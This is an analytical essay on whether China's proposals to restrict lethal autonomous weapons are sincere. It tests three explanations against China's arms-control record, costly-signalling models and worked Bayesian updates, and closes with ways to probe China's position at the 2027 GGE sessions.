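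China kept developing its anti-satellite weapon after 2007. It described tests in 2010 and 2013 as missile defense, but analysts suspected the tests involved the same system, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The United States accused China of another anti-satellite test in 2014, but China called it a missile intercept. By July 2026 the 2007 weapon had evolved into an operational system, according to U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*.

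Foreign criticism may have changed how China tested the missile, but China kept it. The Space Review notes that the 2010 and 2013 tests used targets that were not in orbit, so they left no long-lived debris.

### A promise about use that seems to have mattered

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham found that this promise shaped military planning, even though no inspector can verify it and a leader could abandon it in minutes. Teaching materials for China's missile forces discussed threatening to lower the threshold for nuclear use, but contained no plan for a first strike if the threat failed. In the early 2000s the military debated adding conditions to the pledge, but only the top leaders could change it.

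Cunningham has much less evidence for the past two decades, and a government fighting for survival might ignore the nuclear pledge. Even so, this case makes China's 2018 proposal to ban only the use of autonomous weapons look less empty. If Xi adopted such a rule and the PLA trained its officers to follow it, it might have some effect even if China kept the weapons. But the nuclear pledge came from Mao Zedong and suited China's strategy, and no Chinese leader is known to have ordered the PLA to renounce using autonomous weapons.

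Cunningham also found that central control was weaker over military hacking. Before reforms in 2014 and 2015, PLA hackers apparently stole American companies' secrets without authorization or oversight from China's top leaders. Poor coordination can therefore explain some Chinese behavior, though the leadership later tightened its control.

### Did China learn or adapt?

China joined many arms control agreements in the 1980s and 1990s after decades of denouncing most of them. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked why in "Learning Versus Adaptation" (The China Journal, January 1996). In his terms, a government learns when its beliefs about security change, for example if its officials come to think that mutual restraint can make everyone safer. It adapts when it keeps its old beliefs but changes its tactics, perhaps because refusing to sign has become embarrassing.

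Both kinds of government sign treaties, so counting signatures can't distinguish them. Johnston instead examined how Chinese specialists argued for arms control and whether China accepted limits on its own military power or mainly supported limits on others. He concluded that adaptation explained most of the change, because Chinese policymakers had become more active in arms control but had largely kept their traditional assumptions about power.

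China signed the test ban eight months after the article came out. That decision was harder to explain as a tactical move that gave up little. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that China had received no material reward large enough to explain its signature, and that its leaders had worried about how other countries, especially developing ones, would see them if they blocked the treaty. Concern for its reputation can therefore lead a government to accept real limits. The same concern may also make China keep a promise, though critics of its AI diplomacy often treat it as evidence of insincerity.

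Johnston also thought arms control commitments could affect China's arsenal. In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, another article from 1996, he estimated that China was technically able to make its nuclear force two to three times larger. Whether it did so would depend on its military doctrine, its resources, American decisions and its own arms control commitments. China has since begun a large nuclear buildup, but the test ban never limited how many warheads China could have.

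Other scholars have paid more attention to outside pressure. Evan Medeiros found in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) that American incentives and sanctions played a large part in persuading China to tighten its export controls on nuclear and missile technology. This supports a version of the conditional preference explanation in which China responds less to trust than to what other governments offer or threaten.

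Adaptation, in which a government joins a treaty only because refusing would hurt its interests, is different from deceit. The government may mean to keep its promise when it signs, and may comply for as long as refusing would still hurt it. But it may stop complying when circumstances change, which is a danger for other governments.

### How much the cases can tell us

The rules China proposed or accepted usually left it free to build the weapons they covered.

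| Case | China's commitment or proposal | What China could still do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Joined the protocol in 1998 | Develop, make and keep the weapons | Armed soldiers with laser guns; no breach proved |
| Nuclear testing | Signed the treaty in 1996 but did not ratify it | Build more warheads | Expanded its arsenal; alleged test in 2020 unproved |
| Space weapons | Proposed a treaty that states never adopted | Develop missiles on the ground | Built an operational anti-satellite missile |
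| First use of nuclear weapons | Promised in 1964 not to do it | Build any number of nuclear weapons | Appears to have planned within the promise |

The test ban is the main exception, because it restricted development itself. China's proposals on autonomous weapons are more like the laser protocol and the space treaty. These precedents suggest that China would probably sign a similar ban on autonomous weapons, build everything it allowed and avoid an obvious violation. They offer little support for the claim that China routinely joins treaties in order to break them, although the allegation about nuclear testing, if true, would be serious evidence for it.

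Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they aren't a random sample. Analysts remember the satellite test because it sharply contradicted China's diplomacy, and the laser protocol is relevant here because China chose it as a model. Agreements China quietly kept and weapons it decided not to build attract much less attention. The cases also overlap, since Jiang was in power when China joined the laser protocol, signed the test ban and apparently decided to build anti-satellite weapons.

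Mao made the nuclear pledge, and Hu led China at the time of the satellite test. Xi commands a much stronger military than either of them did and has less need to accept limits in order to slow a superior rival. Cunningham sees more continuity than change between recent leaders, but she thinks a leader with different goals might have made different choices.

Violations were also easier to detect in some of these cases than they would be with autonomous weapons. Foreign governments could track the debris from the 2007 satellite test, and seismometers around the world can detect a large nuclear explosion. A drone that attacks without an operator's approval may leave the same wreckage as one that waited for it, so China's record in those cases is weak evidence of whether it would follow a rule requiring that approval.

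## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

China's leaders could have made most of their statements about military AI just as easily whether they wanted limits or only wanted credit for proposing them. Political scientists call such statements "cheap talk." They may well be true, but a listener can't use them to tell which motive a government has. A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it says, because the act requires a large sacrifice or is hard to reverse.

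### Signals that a bluffer would avoid

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

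Xi has less to fear from voters than an American president does, so a public promise ties his hands less firmly. Foreign governments can still embarrass him if he breaks it. Applying these ideas to AI, CSET treats votes in multilateral bodies as a way of tying hands. It also describes "installment costs," which a government bears later, such as those of sustained verification. By this standard, joining a consensus on a non-binding text is a weak signal, while admitting inspectors year after year would be a strong one.

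Arms control requires a government to show that it will not exploit a rival's restraint. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that costly signals can show this if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain Kydd's reasoning with a game that has a trial round followed by a main round. In each round, two governments decide at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. A benign government gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation. For a hostile government, these two values are reversed. Either kind gets −1 if the other exploits it and 0 if both compete. In the trial round, all payoffs are multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake.

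Suppose each government thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other is benign. A hostile government might cooperate in the trial round to win trust, then exploit that trust in the main round. Pretending lowers its trial-round payoff by α whatever the other side does, because it gets α instead of 2α if the other cooperates, and −α instead of 0 if the other doesn't. But pretending also gives it a 25 percent chance of getting 2 in the main round, or 0.5 on average. It will therefore pretend if α is below 0.5.

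A benign government that cooperates in the trial round gains α in that round and 2 more in the main round if the other government is also benign, but loses α if the other is hostile. Its average gain is 0.25(α + 2) − 0.75α, or 0.5 − 0.5α, so it will cooperate if α is below 1. Cooperation in the trial round identifies a benign government only when α is between 0.5 and 1. If trust falls from 25 to 10 percent, that range narrows to 0.2 to 0.25.

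A useful test is a concession that a government would make if it sincerely wanted limits but not if it were hostile, such as a PLA rule that an operator must approve each target before a swarm attacks it. China's proposed ban on weapons with all five traits is far too small a concession, because even a hostile government could accept it without giving anything up. Scrapping every drone that can choose a target would be too large, because even a sincere government would be afraid of being exploited.

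When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd's model predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Benign players often remained doubtful and competed with each other, especially when initial trust was low. Politicians respond to costly signals, at least in crises. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's types of costly signal affected how members judged another side's resolve.

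Words alone can sometimes be informative too. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modeled crises in which a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first, and found that talk can then change how states see each other's intentions. A hostile statement may provoke a dangerous response, so a state has a reason not to make one lightly. China's calls for limits are unlikely to provoke anyone into arming, so this reason for believing a statement doesn't apply to them.

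### What each explanation predicts

An event is evidence for one explanation over another only if it was more likely under that explanation than under the other. China will almost certainly show new drones at its next air show whether its diplomats and officers disagree, its leaders are insincere, or its leaders are waiting for rivals to accept limits too. Those drones, even if alarming, therefore shouldn't change anyone's view of China's motives.

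The predictions in this table are inferences from the three explanations, and they describe what is likely, not what is certain.

| Evidence | Bureaucratic disagreement | Insincerity | Conditional preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA participation in talks | Officers stall until Xi orders them to take part | Officers refuse, or attend and say nothing specific | Officers take part if the other side also gives something, but may fear exposing weaknesses |
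| MFA and MND wording | Differs on points that matter to the PLA | The same | The same |
| Published PLA rule on human control | Possible, if the PLA can write it to suit itself | Unlikely, unless it is too vague to restrict anything | Fairly likely if rivals have comparable rules |
| Response to a reciprocal offer | Diplomats show interest and the PLA delays | Public praise, then new conditions | A specific counteroffer |
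| Verification | Diplomats are open to it and the PLA resists | Refusal, or checks that would miss violations | Acceptance of mutual checks that protect secrets |
| Export rules | Rules that arms makers get around | No limits on products that sell | Limits if competing exporters accept them too |
| Draft treaty near China's stated terms | Delay or a sudden reversal when the PLA objects | New objections, or reliance on another state's veto | Support, provided that the main rivals join |

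Official wording is the least useful of these kinds of evidence. China's foreign and defense ministries have so far said much the same in public, which counts slightly against bureaucratic disagreement but doesn't help distinguish insincerity from conditional preference.

Talks on a narrow subject would be more informative. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) suggested that the two countries begin by ranking military uses of AI by risk and exchanging selected information about how they test it. A PLA officer who explained how the PLA tests target-recognition software would be giving away valuable information, unlike one who read out a Chinese position paper.

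China's response to a reciprocal offer can be evidence only if another government makes a serious one. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command in September 2026. Whichever explanation is right, China would probably refuse to hold back on its own while the United States expanded its forces, so a refusal would do very little to tell the explanations apart.

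Export rules are useful evidence because foreign buyers have the product, which makes a violation harder to hide than one inside a PLA base. Military exports also need approval from both the CMC and the State Council, so an enforced ban on selling drones that choose their own targets would suggest that the Party's military leadership and the government had agreed on a limit that cost Chinese firms money. But China might also adopt such a ban to keep its best technology at home, so outsiders would need to look at its other actions too.

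### Why publishing a rule matters

The United States has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers every stage from design and development to use in battle, and does not prohibit LAWS. It requires human judgment, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this does not mean that a person must control the weapon manually. People can exercise that judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

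The directive's procedures are more specific. The military has to test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its commander intended has to break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases. By law, the Pentagon has to notify Congress of any waiver.

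A published Chinese equivalent could leave the PLA just as much freedom, but it would still let outsiders compare what officials say with what the rule requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Anyone can read the directive and see that it also provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Outsiders can't check the PLA's assurances this way without a published Chinese rule.

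A public rule also makes changes easier to notice. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth, warning that a hurried update could cut testing or limit commanders' judgment. Chinese legislators are unlikely to question the PLA like this, but foreign governments could if China published a rule they could cite.

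If the American update loosened the US rule, a China willing only to match its rivals' limits would have less to match. Its failure to publish a rule would then be weaker evidence against conditional preference.

A PLA rule would count as a costly signal only if it specified who must approve a target, which weapons it covers and who may grant exceptions. Under any of the three explanations, the PLA could publish a rule that merely called for "human control".

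### Two updates with invented numbers

Bayes's rule shows how much an event should change an observer's opinion. The observer multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of the event if that explanation is true, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that the new probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Suppose an observer considers the three explanations equally likely, and the PLA then refuses to talk about military AI. The observer thinks the chance of a refusal was 80 percent under bureaucratic disagreement, 80 percent under insincerity and 50 percent under conditional preference. These likelihoods are invented, as are the ones for a published rule below. Because the explanations started out equally likely, the new probability of each is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three, which is 2.1. Disagreement and insincerity are each at 0.8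 / 2.1, or about 38 percent, and conditional preference is at 0.5 / 2.1, or about 24 percent.

Now suppose the observer starts again from equal chances, and the PLA publishes a binding rule on human control. The likelihoods this time are 30, 5 and 60 percent.

| Explanation | Starting chance | Invented likelihood of a refusal | Chance after a refusal | Invented likelihood of a binding rule | Chance after a binding rule |
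|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic disagreement | 33% | 0.8 | 38% | 0.3 | 32% |
| Insincerity | 33% | 0.8 | 38% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Conditional preference | 33% | 0.5 | 24% | 0.6 | 63% |

The refusal makes conditional preference somewhat less likely, but disagreement and insincerity remain equally probable because the refusal was equally likely under both. The PLA's actual refusals to discuss AI with the Pentagon also don't help observers choose between those two. The published rule is much more informative because the observer thought insincere leaders would almost never allow one.

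If both events happened, the chances would be about 41 percent for disagreement, 7 percent for insincerity and 52 percent for conditional preference. This assumes that, under each explanation, a refusal to talk would make the rule neither more nor less likely.

The absence of a rule is also evidence if the PLA had a fair opportunity to publish one. The likelihoods would then be 70, 95 and 40 percent, and equal starting chances would become about 34, 46 and 20 percent. The probability of insincerity would rise, but by far less than it would fall if the PLA published a rule.

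The results are only as reliable as the likelihoods used. Someone who thinks a frightened military would be very secretive might put the chance of a refusal under conditional preference at 70 percent instead of 50. The refusal would then leave the three explanations at about 35, 35 and 30 percent, almost where they started. Two analysts who agree on what the PLA did can therefore disagree about what it shows, but stating their likelihoods would at least show them where they differ.

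### Why the evidence may stay weak

Secrecy hides much of what an observer would need to know. Gregory Allen wrote in a 2022 CSIS commentary that the United States knew very little about how robustly China tests military AI or what procedures it has to prevent accidents. Stokes adds that much military AI is software, which satellites cannot photograph. The PLA may already have a strict but classified rule on human control. If so, the lack of a published rule would reflect its habit of secrecy rather than its view of autonomous weapons.

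Software also makes compliance with a limit hard to check. *Defining Autonomy* argues that a program that chooses targets and assigns drones to attack them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Inspectors who examined only the drones would then miss the weapon. If nobody can tell whether China is complying, even years under a treaty might not reveal whether it meant to comply.

China's leaders may also want limits on some weapons and not on others, so averaging the evidence across all weapons would be meaningless. It makes more sense to ask what a particular decision-maker wants for a particular kind of weapon.

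If China's leaders have given diplomats and soldiers different roles, an officer's refusal to talk may be the leaders' policy. Leaders who know that foreigners treat the presence of PLA officers as a good sign can also send a few and tell them to say nothing. The more openly other governments rely on a sign that takes little effort to produce, the easier it is to fake.

Foreign analysts may also see more coordination than there is. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see others as more centralized and deliberate than they are. An American who reads a Geneva speech alongside a drone announcement may see a single plan behind two offices' routine work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers similarly treated the abilities of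 Google DeepMind, a private company's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

Even a clear signal may not remain valid for long. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure its rivals about advanced AI, describe two problems that also apply to China. A state's intentions can change, for instance when new people take office. And a state that shows restraint while it is weak may behave differently once it is strong, because an aggressive government can wait until then to act. A binding PLA rule published in 2027 would be good evidence about Xi's intentions that year but weaker evidence about what China would do as the leading military power.

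### What each answer would mean for other governments

If the problem is bureaucratic disagreement, an assurance from the MFA means little until the PLA has accepted it. Other governments should ask for PLA officers to join talks and for the CMC to endorse any commitment, and should raise the most important points with Xi himself. They should circulate drafts early enough for the PLA to object before Chinese diplomats agree to them. Publicly accusing China of lying might weaken the Chinese officials who want limits.

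If China's leaders are insincere, praising their proposals rewards them even though they have conceded nothing. Other governments should propose broader wording and make China accept or reject it in public. They should rely only on limits whose violation they could detect, and should continue to develop defenses against drone swarms. An agreement might still be useful, since a government may obey a rule it doesn't want if breaking it would have serious consequences.

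If China would accept limits provided its rivals did too, its buildup would be partly a result of American and Russian resistance to a treaty. Reassurance could then achieve something that pressure could not. For example, the United States could offer to delay fielding one type of swarm for a year if China did the same, and extend the arrangement if it worked.

Governments have to act before they know which explanation is right. Treating a wary China as a cheat could lead to an arms race that neither side wanted, while trusting an insincere China could leave a rival at a disadvantage in a war. A limited reciprocal offer reduces both dangers, because the side that makes it can withdraw if China does not respond. The offer has to cover a weapon that China wants, because even an insincere government would accept limits on one it did not want.

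### The 2027 sessions as a test

The GGE meets in March and August 2027 to begin work under its new mandate. Because the instrument's legal status is still open, China doesn't have to commit itself at either session. But other delegations could learn a good deal by asking China specific questions in March and comparing its answers with its behavior in August.

Other states could begin by asking China what would make conditions "mature" enough for it to support treaty negotiations. China could also say whether the group's working description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is sufficient and, if not, which words have to change. If other states accepted its changes and China returned in August with new conditions, that would fit insincerity, but it would also fit bureaucratic disagreement if the PLA had only just read the text. If China's preference for limits is conditional, its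 remaining objections should be mostly about which states would join and how anyone would check their compliance.

Delegations also need a draft that would require China to give something up. China's condition for acceptable weapons is that people can suspend them at any time. Another government could turn this into a draft ban on lethal autonomous weapons that no one can stop after launch, with an exception for missiles fired at a target that a person has chosen. Because the ban might rule out swarms that continue an attack after losing contact with their operator, supporting it would be stronger evidence of sincerity than anything China has endorsed in the GGE so far.

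China's support would mean less if Russia or the United States had already rejected the draft. The chair could reduce this problem by collecting written positions from all delegations before the debate. Someone could also propose that the treaty take effect only after China, Russia and the United States had all ratified it. A government with a conditional preference should welcome this clause, because it would never have to restrain itself alone. An insincere government might accept it too, expecting the United States to stay out. China's agreement would show little, but if China rejected the clause without a good reason, the conditional preference explanation would be much harder to defend.

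China may repeat its existing position at both sessions. That is somewhat more likely if its leaders are insincere or undecided than if they are waiting for a fair offer, but experienced negotiators also avoid revealing their terms two years before a deadline. Analysts should write down before March how likely they think each response is under each explanation, because after the sessions it will be easy to believe they had expected whatever China did.
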